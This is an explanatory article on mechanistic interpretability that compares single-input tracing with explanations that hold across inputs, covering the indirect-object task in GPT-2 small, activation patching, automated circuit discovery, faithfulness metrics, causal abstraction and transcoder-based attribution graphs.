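# Explaining neural networks by structure that holds across inputs or by tracing a single input

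## Two ways to explain what a network did

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. The network's procedure comes from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out what procedure it uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two questions that have driven this work: why a model made one particular decision, and how it solves a whole class of problems. The paper reserves the word "mechanistic" for research on the second question.

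A small language model given the words "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" will probably continue with "Mary". A single-trace explanation describes the internal activity and connections that produced that output on that one sentence. A counterfactually robust explanation cites structure that still predicts the model's behaviour when researchers change the sentence or the model's internal state. Such structure might be a part that detects repeated names, whatever the names are. Researchers test this kind of explanation with counterfactual inputs, which are changed versions of a sentence that show what the model would have done instead.

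The two approaches overlap. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the important parts of a model back from its output, but they found each link by intervening on the model and averaging the effect over many sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several kinds of intervention that need only a single prompt. Some tracing methods avoid interventions. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) explains one prediction at a time, and ACC++, introduced in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), extracts its explanation from a single run of the model.

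### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. They work on tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, and are trained to predict the next token (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024).

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it. Every token position has its own stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The numbers the model computes during a run are its activations, which, unlike its weights, change with the input.

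Two kinds of component write to the stream, attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the stream at one token and writing to it at another. It determines where to read by comparing a "query" vector, computed at the receiving position, with a "key" vector at each position it could read from. What it copies is determined separately. An MLP layer works on each position independently. GPT-2 small, the model used in many of the experiments, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

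After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. The computation from tokens to logits is called a forward pass. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. If the logit of "Mary" is 2 higher than the logit of "John", the model gives "Mary" about 7.4 times the probability of "John" (e² ≈ 7.4). Heimersheim and Nanda trust this logit difference more than other measures. Components add their outputs to the stream, so each adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference, whereas its effect on a probability depends on how high the probability already was. A component that raises the logits of all names equally also has no effect on the difference.

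### The task with John and Mary

In the example sentence, John is the subject and Mary the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022, using sentences generated from 15 templates with slots for names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small assigned a higher probability to the indirect object than to the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. The probability of the correct name averaged only 49%, since the rest went to other continuations.

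They proposed that the model solves the task in three steps:

1. Find the names in the sentence (John, Mary, John).
2. Suppress the name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the other one (Mary).

Different attention heads carry out the steps. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before and where. At the last token, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up the signal and turn the name mover heads' attention away from John. The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues checked the parts separately. When they simulated a name mover head attending fully to a name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they disrupted the S-inhibition heads' influence, the name movers'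 attention shifted back towards the subject.

The full account has 26 heads in seven classes. Previous token heads and induction heads provide another route to the duplicate signal, negative name mover heads work against the right answer, and backup name mover heads take over when the regular ones fail. Together the heads form a circuit, which is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a given behaviour. The circuit covers 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. Its discoverers did not analyse the MLP layers in any detail, and they could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

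GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and has 117 million parameters, and later research has found that even IOI is more complicated than first described. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* reports that circuits for individual IOI sentences fall into clusters that identify the name by different mechanisms. Researchers still use the task. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) used it in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* to compare circuit-finding methods on four models up to Llama-3.1 8B, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies the IOI sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

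### Patching and ablation

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from a run on another input and measures the change in output. It takes three runs, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) sets out as a standard workflow. With the IOI sentence they look like this:

- **Clean run.** The model processes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the researcher saves its activations.
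- **Corrupted run.** The model processes a changed sentence in which, say, Sally gives the drink. No name is repeated any more. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use this corruption because it leaves John and Mary about equally probable.
- **Patched run.** The model processes the Sally sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, perhaps the output of a single head at the last token, with the value saved from the clean run. Everything downstream then computes as usual.

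If the logit difference moves back towards its clean value, the patched activation carried information that distinguishes the two sentences. Restoring the behaviour in this way shows that the activation was sufficient for it. Researchers can also do the reverse and put a corrupted activation into the clean run. If that breaks the behaviour, the activation was necessary.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching in the two directions can give different results. Suppose a component works only when heads A and B both deliver their signals. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run has no effect, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks the behaviour. If either head's signal is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, while corrupting A alone does no harm because B still delivers its signal. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore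 miss part of a mechanism.

The choice of corrupted sentence matters as much. With Sally as the giver, patching locates the parts that detect whether a name is repeated. With Mary as the giver, the right answer becomes John, and patching locates the parts that track which name is the indirect object and where it appears. Patching does not reveal parts that respond the same way to the original and corrupted sentences, such as any that only detect that a name should come next. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result supports claims only about the distribution of prompts used to obtain it.

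Wang and colleagues used a finer version, path patching, which changes a head's output only as a chosen later component receives it. This separates the head's direct influence on that component from influence that passes through other heads. They used it to work back from the logits to the name movers, then to the S-inhibition heads, and so on. The interchange intervention uses the same kind of swap but compares the result with that of a matching swap in a simple causal model.

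Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to a value from another input. Zero is the simplest choice and arguably the worst, because later layers may depend on the component's usual level of activity and fail for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used averages over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This kept the grammatical information but erased which name appeared twice.

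### Letting an algorithm find the circuit

Patching by hand is slow. A graph of GPT-2 small with attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, and an edge wherever one component's output can feed into another, has 32,491 edges. Testing each edge takes a separate forward pass.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts from the full graph and works from the output back towards the input. At each edge it substitutes the corrupted activation and measures how much further the model's predicted probabilities move from the original ones. If the extra movement is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. In one test, the model had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges,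 and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On IOI, all the heads in the circuit they display belong to the 2022 circuit. The results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts, and the algorithm failed in some settings.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each patch without performing it. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

(corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient of the loss at v's input)

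where the loss is just the task score with its sign reversed, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes when v's input changes slightly. Two forward passes and one backward pass, the computation that yields gradients, are enough to score every edge. The weak point is that a gradient describes small changes only. It can be zero at the clean input even though the full jump to the corrupted value would alter the output a great deal. Hanna and colleagues therefore proposed EAP-IG (the added letters stand for integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs. Five steps sufficed in their tests.

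The method then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores, so edges that work against the right answer can stay in. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that had 1–2% of the edges and recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, still call EAP-IG the state of the art, although Arad and colleagues report that combining methods and selecting edges more carefully did as well or slightly better on several tasks.

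These methods need a clean and a corrupted prompt for every example (*CircuitKIT*, 2026). Researchers usually average the scores over hundreds or thousands of these pairs, which makes the result a circuit for the task. The scoring doesn't require averaging, though. Wu and colleagues ran a method closely related to EAP-IG on 1,000 sentences one at a time and got a circuit for each.

### Measuring faithfulness

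A circuit is only useful as an explanation if it behaves like the network it came from. Faithfulness is the degree to which the circuit alone reproduces the full network's behaviour. To measure it, researchers run the clean sentence but hold every edge outside the circuit at its corrupted value. With M for a score such as the logit difference,

faithfulness = (M_circuit(clean) − M_circuit(corrupted)) / (M_full(clean) − M_full(corrupted))

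In an invented example, the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 on the clean sentence and 0.5 on the corrupted one. The circuit reaches 3.3 on the clean sentence. Its logit difference on the corrupted sentence must also be 0.5, because every edge, inside or outside the circuit, then has its corrupted value. Faithfulness is therefore (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit reproduces none of the change between the two sentences. Values above 1 are possible, typically when a circuit omits heads that normally suppress the right answer.

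Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for the 2022 circuit, but they used mean ablation and compared the circuit's logit difference directly with the full model's 3.56, without subtracting a corrupted score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that small, seemingly reasonable changes to the ablation method can substantially change the scores of several circuits, including the IOI circuit.

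The faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) computes faithfulness for each pair of prompts and then takes the mean. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the full model's score changes by 4.0 on one pair and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's changes by 4.0 and −0.5. The ratios of the circuit's change to the full model's are 1 and −1, so their mean is 0. Adding up the changes before dividing gives 3.5 / 4.5, or 0.78. Wu and colleagues found that very poor scores on single prompts tend to come from cases like the second pair, where the full model's change is small, and they regard most of these scores as harmless.

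### What "more informative" could mean

A trace of the sentence about John and Mary shows that the second "John" sent a signal to the last position, that certain heads then read "Mary", and how much each added to the logit. An attribution graph traces a prompt through the features active on it and their linear effects on one another. An account drawn from thousands of IOI sentences describes how the model generally handles a repeated name and leaves out whatever was specific to John, Mary and the store. The two kinds of account can identify the same parts. The traces in *Information Flow Routes*, for example, pass through the same task-specific heads that patching had found. People still disagree about which kind is more informative, and they use that word in at least three senses.

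An explanation that holds across inputs answers more what-if questions, such as what the model would have written if Mary had given the drink, or if the S-inhibition heads had been silent. Patching on the single prompt can show the effect of silencing the heads for this sentence, but not whether the effect would be the same for a sentence about Peter and Anna at the station.

A second sense is predicting what the model will do on inputs that nobody used to find the explanation. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating the indirect object as well should cause errors. They tested this by inserting a sentence in the middle saying that Mary had a good day. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself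 cause the errors. They conceded that someone could have thought of the test without knowing the circuit.

The third is control, where the explanation shows where to intervene to change the behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues include both prediction and control in their definition of understanding a network, but an explanation can be good for one and poor for the other. Wang and colleagues knew that the name mover heads write the answer, and could predict which name they would copy. But when they knocked out all these heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads wrote the answer instead.

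## The case for structure that holds across inputs

Anyone can download GPT-2 small, read all its weights and record every activation as it runs, but a complete list of causes does not fully explain the model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) begin *Causal Abstraction* with this observation. Researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a neural network, in the sense that vectors, weights and activation functions account for everything it does. But people cannot learn from these facts alone what principles underlie the behaviour or how to act on them. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, note that somebody could in principle write out a language model in full as one enormous mathematical function. The result would be correct but useless for explaining why the model behaved as it did in a particular context.

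A single-trace explanation is far smaller than that, because tracing methods keep only the activations that contributed most to the output. On the view set out here, a bigger problem than size is that a trace is too specific. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird trained to peck at anything red is shown a crimson target and pecks. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. Saying that it pecked because the target was red gives less detail but correctly implies that it would have pecked at the scarlet one too. A trace of the sentence about John and Mary resembles the crimson explanation, because it lists what was active on that occasion without showing which parts could have been different without changing the answer.

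### What-if questions

Most of the philosophical basis for this view comes from James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his account, one variable directly causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stayed fixed. Explaining an outcome means showing what it depends on in this sense, which lets us say what would have happened if things had been different. For example, the formula that relates a sliding block's acceleration to the slope's angle and friction explains the block's motion because it also gives the acceleration on a steeper or smoother slope. The formula has to remain true when somebody tilts the slope, a property Woodward calls invariance. Invariance comes in degrees, and a relationship that holds under a wider range of changes lets us answer more questions about what would happen under different conditions.

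This account allows explanations of a single event, since we can answer a what-if question about the John and Mary sentence by silencing one attention head. The argument for structure that holds across inputs is therefore only that it explains more.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit reached a related position from a different puzzle. In "Program Explanation: A General Perspective" (1990) and other papers from that period, they asked how a general property can explain an event when something more specific physically caused it. In one example, a closed glass flask cracks when the water inside it boils. Particular molecules broke the glass, but the temperature of the water also helps explain the crack, because at that temperature some molecules were almost certain to hit the glass hard enough, even if those particular ones had missed. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for"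 the crack, much as a computer program ensures that some physical process will carry out each step.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small, which write the answer when the name movers can't, are a similar case. A trace showing the name movers at work would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that the model could do without them. The description "The model suppresses the repeated name and outputs the other one" is true with or without the name movers. Jackson and Pettit argued that the general story contains information about the other ways things could have gone. They accepted that the molecular story contains information about what actually happened that the general story lacks.

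### Why one run fits many computations

A stronger argument comes from an old dispute about what it takes for a physical object to perform a computation. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that ordinary objects, including rocks, implement every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a simple abstract computer that moves between a fixed set of states. For example, an automaton might go through the states A, B, A, B. At four successive moments, a rock is in the exact physical states p1, p2, p3 and p4, which differ slightly because its surroundings keep acting on it. If we define A as "p1 or p3" and B as "p2 or p4", the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B. Other definitions would make it go through any other sequence of the same length.

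David Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996). In the automaton, A leads to B whenever A occurs, but Putnam's definitions cover only the four states that the rock happened to pass through, not what it would have done in any other. To implement a computation, Chalmers argued, a system must also be disposed to make the transitions that did not come up on that run. He found that any object containing a clock and a dial can still meet this requirement for an automaton without inputs, so he added a second requirement. The states of an interesting computation have components, and each component must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, with the parts influencing one another as the components do.

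A trace of a neural network is much less arbitrary than Putnam's labels for the rock, because researchers have the network's weights as well as a record of one run. The weights determine what the network would do from any other state. But researchers also want to say what an activation represents, and a single run still leaves them much of the freedom Putnam had in choosing labels.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

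A researcher might study a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. On the input (2, 3, 2) it outputs 7, and the researcher finds that a group of neurons in a middle layer holds the value 5. The network might have computed x + y first and then added z, or computed y + z first and then added x. Both sums are 5 on this input, so the researcher can't tell from this run's values which one the network computed.

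The researcher now runs the network on (4, 5, 7), saves the site's value and puts it into the run on (2, 3, 2).

| What the site holds | Its value on (2, 3, 2) | Its value on (4, 5, 7) | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y, used by later layers | 5 | 9 | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| y + z, used by later layers | 5 | 12 | 2 + 12 = 14 |
| Either sum, ignored by later layers | 5 | 9 or 12 | 7 |

In this example the site's value is easy to read, so looking at it on the second input would already separate x + y from y + z. In a real network the site holds a vector whose meaning is unknown, so the output is usually the better guide. The last row shows another reason to swap, which is that a site can carry a sum the network never uses, and only an intervention will reveal that. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might recover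 the word from the ripples, but that would not be evidence that the pond represents the word.

Causal abstraction makes this kind of test general. It is a relation in which a simple causal model and a network respond alike to matching interventions. A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from the values of others. An algorithm such as "add x and y, then add z" is a causal model, and so is a neural network, with activations as its variables. To intervene is to override a rule and fix the variable's value by hand. Comparing the two models takes a translation of network states into states of the algorithm, and a translation of interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that has a translation,

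translate(network after i) = algorithm after translate(i)

In the simplest version, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and no neuron belongs to two groups. The network may keep more detail than the algorithm. If the group for the middle variable held x and y separately and later layers added them, the algorithm with x + y as its middle step would still be a correct abstraction.

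An interchange intervention makes the swap in the table and checks the result against the same swap in the causal model. The input being processed is called the base, and the input that supplies the new value is called the source. Because the new value comes from a real run, the method avoids some of the unnatural internal states that cruder interventions create.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps on which the network and the causal model give the same output. If base and source are always the same input, it reduces to ordinary accuracy. The score depends on which swaps the researcher tries. With (4, 5, 4) as the source, both accounts of the adding network predict 11, so that swap can't separate them. But if the site holds x + y and the researcher draws every number at random from 1 to 10, the correct account scores 100% and the account with y + z scores 6.7%,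 because it matches the network only when x and z change by the same amount from base to source.

Geiger and colleagues use a task called hierarchical equality, which psychologists have used to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if the shapes match within both pairs or within neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that a separate group of four neurons handles each pair. With three possible shapes there are only 81 inputs, so they could check every swap, including those that replace both intermediate results at once with values from two different inputs, and the network and the algorithm agreed on all of them.

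### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions check that the output changes when it should. Researchers can use causal scrubbing, which Chan and co-workers published in 2022, to check for changes that shouldn't happen. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about which parts of the network compute which variables, then replaces activations throughout with values from other inputs. For connections that don't matter under the hypothesis, these inputs are chosen at random from the whole dataset, and for the rest they are chosen at random from those that give the relevant variable the same value. The procedure works backwards from the output and treats every replacement value in the same way, so it eventually intervenes on every connection. The resulting loss in performance measures how much the hypothesis leaves out or gets wrong.

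In the adding network, suppose we hypothesize that the site holds x + y. On the base (2, 3, 2), scrubbing may replace the site's value with its value on (1, 4, 9), because 1 + 4 is also 5. The output should stay at 7. If the site instead holds y + z, its new value is 13 and the output becomes 15. Scrubbing also gives any direct connection from x to the output a random value, since under this hypothesis x affects the output only through the site.

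As Geiger and colleagues point out, scrubbing uses the simple causal model only to choose inputs and never intervenes on it. A good score therefore means that the hypothesis left out nothing important, which is weaker than showing that the network and the model respond the same way to the same change. An uninformative hypothesis can also pass. If it treats every detail of the input as relevant, the only permitted replacement is the original input, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score. Scrubbing is most useful for rejecting hypotheses short enough to be interesting.

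### Variables spread across many neurons

Trained networks rarely give each variable its own neurons. For example, if one neuron holds s + t and another holds s − t, swapping either neuron's value changes both s and t. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one coordinate that depends only on s and another that depends only on t, so swapping a coordinate changes only one of the two quantities.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically. The researcher picks a layer, decides how many coordinates to reserve for each variable of the algorithm, and then repeats these steps:

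1. Run the network on a base and a source, and take the activation vector from each.
2. Rotate both vectors with the same matrix.
3. Replace the base's reserved coordinates with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish the run.
5. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the matching swap, and adjust the matrix to reduce the difference.

The network's weights stay fixed during the search. Once the matrix stops improving, the researcher measures interchange-intervention accuracy on swaps left out of the search.

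In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe how researchers looked for the steps of an algorithm in a network that had learned hierarchical equality from data instead of having its weights set by hand. Inspecting the weights revealed nothing, and matching groups of neurons to the steps failed, but rotating one hidden layer was enough to reveal the two equality judgements. Supporters of the view have this kind of result in mind because the account predicts the network's answer for combinations of internal values that no single input would produce.

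### The objection from flexible maps

DAS uses rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits researchers to them. Any invertible map from activations to new coordinates would do, however contorted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the limit. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

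- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each step of the algorithm its own.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because a sufficiently flexible map can act as a lookup table. Each input produces a different activation, so the map can send that activation to whatever value the algorithm's variable has on that input. After a swap, the map only needs to return some activation from which the later layers will produce the algorithm's answer, and the third condition guarantees that one exists. The last condition, which is easy to overlook, limits the theorem to algorithms that give the same answers as the network. The theorem still covers every way of computing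 the right answers, and an analysis that would have confirmed any of them can't identify the one the network uses.

The same group then checked whether such maps can be learned in practice. They trained small networks on hierarchical equality and compared rotations with more flexible maps, built from reversible neural networks. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer for two of the three algorithms, which would normally suggest that the equality judgements are harder to reach there. With the flexible maps, the drop vanished. The most flexible map still scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. However, one algorithm, which copies the first object and computes the rest in one step, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small to find the solution.

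They also used the IOI task, with language models from the Pythia family. The algorithm's only internal variable recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but flexible maps also aligned the algorithm with the smaller models. That alignment was less accurate once the smaller models were fully trained. Alignment was perfect with randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to get the task right at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored close to 100% from the beginning. This strongly suggests that the map was doing the task, since an untrained network still carries information about its input and a powerful map can compute the rest.

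One response is to keep the maps linear. On the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would hope if the method detects something real. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they too may learn a little of the task. However, Geiger and colleagues worry that requiring linear maps would hide real structure, and small recurrent networks are known to store sequences non-linearly. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, nobody has yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, although Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

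Geiger, Harding and Icard liken the theorem to Putnam's argument and accept that, with no limit on the maps, a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers. Even a contorted map gives perfect control in principle, since it specifies which internal change will produce which result. But they deny that every such implementation is an explanation. People want explanations that carry over to untried inputs, and a map foreign to the way the network works is unlikely to provide them. They cite Huang and co-workers, who used only linear maps to locate variables and found that this helped predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task. They also remark that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty learning the maps, but this is true only of the algorithm that copies the first object. Sutter and colleagues learned the maps for the other algorithms easily enough to cause concern.

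The best evidence for their reply comes from Sutter and colleagues' own paper. In an extra experiment on IOI, they tested the map on sentences whose names were all different from those used to train it, and accuracy collapsed. The learned maps had worked well on new sentences with familiar names, so they had done more than memorise examples, but they had not captured anything about repeated names in general. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be central to causal abstraction. Their objection shows that high interchange-intervention accuracy does not by itself prove an explanation correct. It is a much weaker objection to requiring structure that holds across inputs, because the maps that make the method look uninformative fail when the inputs change. Researchers still have not agreed how flexible a map may be, or how different the test inputs must be from the ones used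 to fit it.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) also examines how far a finding reaches. It sorts evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's scheme, which separates associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. Evidence of one type does not support claims of a stronger type. The paper's running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

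| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be decoded from that layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new attempts to get round the model's safeguards |
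| On one prompt where the model complied, a different activation would have made it refuse | The change would have caused refusal on that run | The change would do the same on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that the wording of about half could suggest a stronger conclusion than the method supported. A typical case is a paper that reports a patching experiment and refers to "the" circuit for a behaviour, although other circuits might produce the same behaviour. The estimate of half is rough, partly because the study was a pilot. It also rated claims by mapping common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" onto Pearl's scheme, so some of the mismatches may be habits of phrasing. Joshi and colleagues call the mismatches potential gaps and do not say that the underlying findings are wrong.

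Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about a single prompt largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which is more debatable. Their view holds in medicine, where nobody can give the same patient the drug and also withhold it. But a researcher can rerun a neural network on the same prompt with one activation changed and look at the output. The researcher must still decide what to hold fixed during the second run, and Joshi and colleagues list the question of when patching gives the right counterfactual answer as open.

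The argument partly supports the case for cross-input structure, since a result from one prompt does not establish a mechanism that works on others. It also limits that case, because a common fault in the pilot study was generalising from a single distribution of inputs. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow, and the rival explanations their evidence can't tell apart. They illustrate the last of these with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Applied to the 2022 IOI circuit, their standard would permit a claim about the average logit difference under mean ablation, on sentences built from 15 templates. A broader claim would require testing the circuit on other sentences.

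## The case for tracing one input

Someone who sees a language model refuse a harmless request usually wants to know why it refused that particular request. They don't need to claim that the same mechanism works on other prompts, so Joshi and colleagues' warning doesn't apply. A circuit averaged over thousands of requests could even mislead them, because the model may have handled this one differently.

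Patching also requires the researcher to first define a task, write sentences for it and pick a corrupted version of each. Tracing starts from the model's output and works backwards. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how a small language model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and finds two main paths. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at "Michael Jordan" and raises the score of basketball while lowering that of football. Patching with a sentence about a footballer would reveal the second path but probably not the first, because both sentences ask for a sport.

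Tracing can also reveal mechanisms that nobody had thought of. Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both need a hypothesis to test, and a trace can suggest one. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) used traces to generate hypotheses about FLUX.1 [schnell], a model that turns a written description into an image by removing noise in four steps. They looked through roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis. Some of the hypotheses concerned the model's mistakes, such as colours that leak from one object to another, wrong counts and ignored negations. Because they selected the graphs for this purpose, their case studies can't be used to estimate how often a graph is useful.

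The remaining argument is that if a model handles half the sentences in a set one way and half another way, a circuit averaged over the set may describe neither half. GPT-2 small's handling of the IOI task is an example.

### Replacing neurons with features

A trace made of individual neurons is hard to read because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property such as "the text is in French" or "this word is a first name".

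Ameisen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, get round the problem by training a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers. A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP layer and predicts its output, but it has far more units and only a few are active at once. They use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

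activations at layer ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ · stream at layer ℓ)

predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = sum over layers k ≤ ℓ of (D_k→ℓ · activations at layer k)

E and D, the encoder and the decoder, are matrices of learned weights. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise.

Training tries to make the sum of two quantities as small as possible:

error = sum over layers of ‖predicted MLP output − true MLP output‖²

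sparsity penalty = λ · sum over features of tanh(c · ‖feature's decoder weights‖ · feature's activation)

The function tanh rises from 0 and flattens just below 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty therefore roughly measures the number of active features. The constant c determines how soon the curve flattens, and λ determines how much accuracy the transcoder loses in exchange for keeping that number low.

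The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, of which 235 were active, and an error of 21.7%. Training transcoders takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for a 9-billion-parameter open model would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI training.

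Letting features write to many layers makes the traces shorter. Models often boost the same information in layer after layer, and a separate transcoder for each layer represents every boost as a new feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to follow, but it may leave out part of what the model does. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other over several layers, an interaction that the cross-layer graph doesn't show.

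### From a replacement model to a graph

Researchers can then use the transcoder to build a replacement model, a copy of the network in which transcoder features replace the MLP layers. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts the original got wrong. It also excluded those on which the original was more than 80% confident, which made it harder than ordinary text. Even so, a copy that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to any particular output, and its errors build up from layer to layer.

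Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the copy to fit the prompt they want to explain. This local replacement model differs from the general one in three ways:

1. Every attention head keeps the attention pattern it had when the original model processed the prompt.
2. The normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, keep the scaling factors from that run.
3. Each MLP layer's output gets a fixed correction equal to the difference between its true value and the transcoder's prediction.

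With these changes, the local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is no evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point, which is exact at that point but may diverge from the curve elsewhere.

Freezing the attention patterns and scaling factors also makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, although it means that the graph can't explain why a head attended where it did. An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error corrections and the possible output tokens. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is

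edge weight = (activation of s) · (virtual weight from s to t)

The virtual weight is how much t's input rises for each unit of s. It adds up the effects of every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads that doesn't pass through another feature. The part that comes directly through the residual stream is the same for every prompt, so it is a starting point for mapping the model's global weights.

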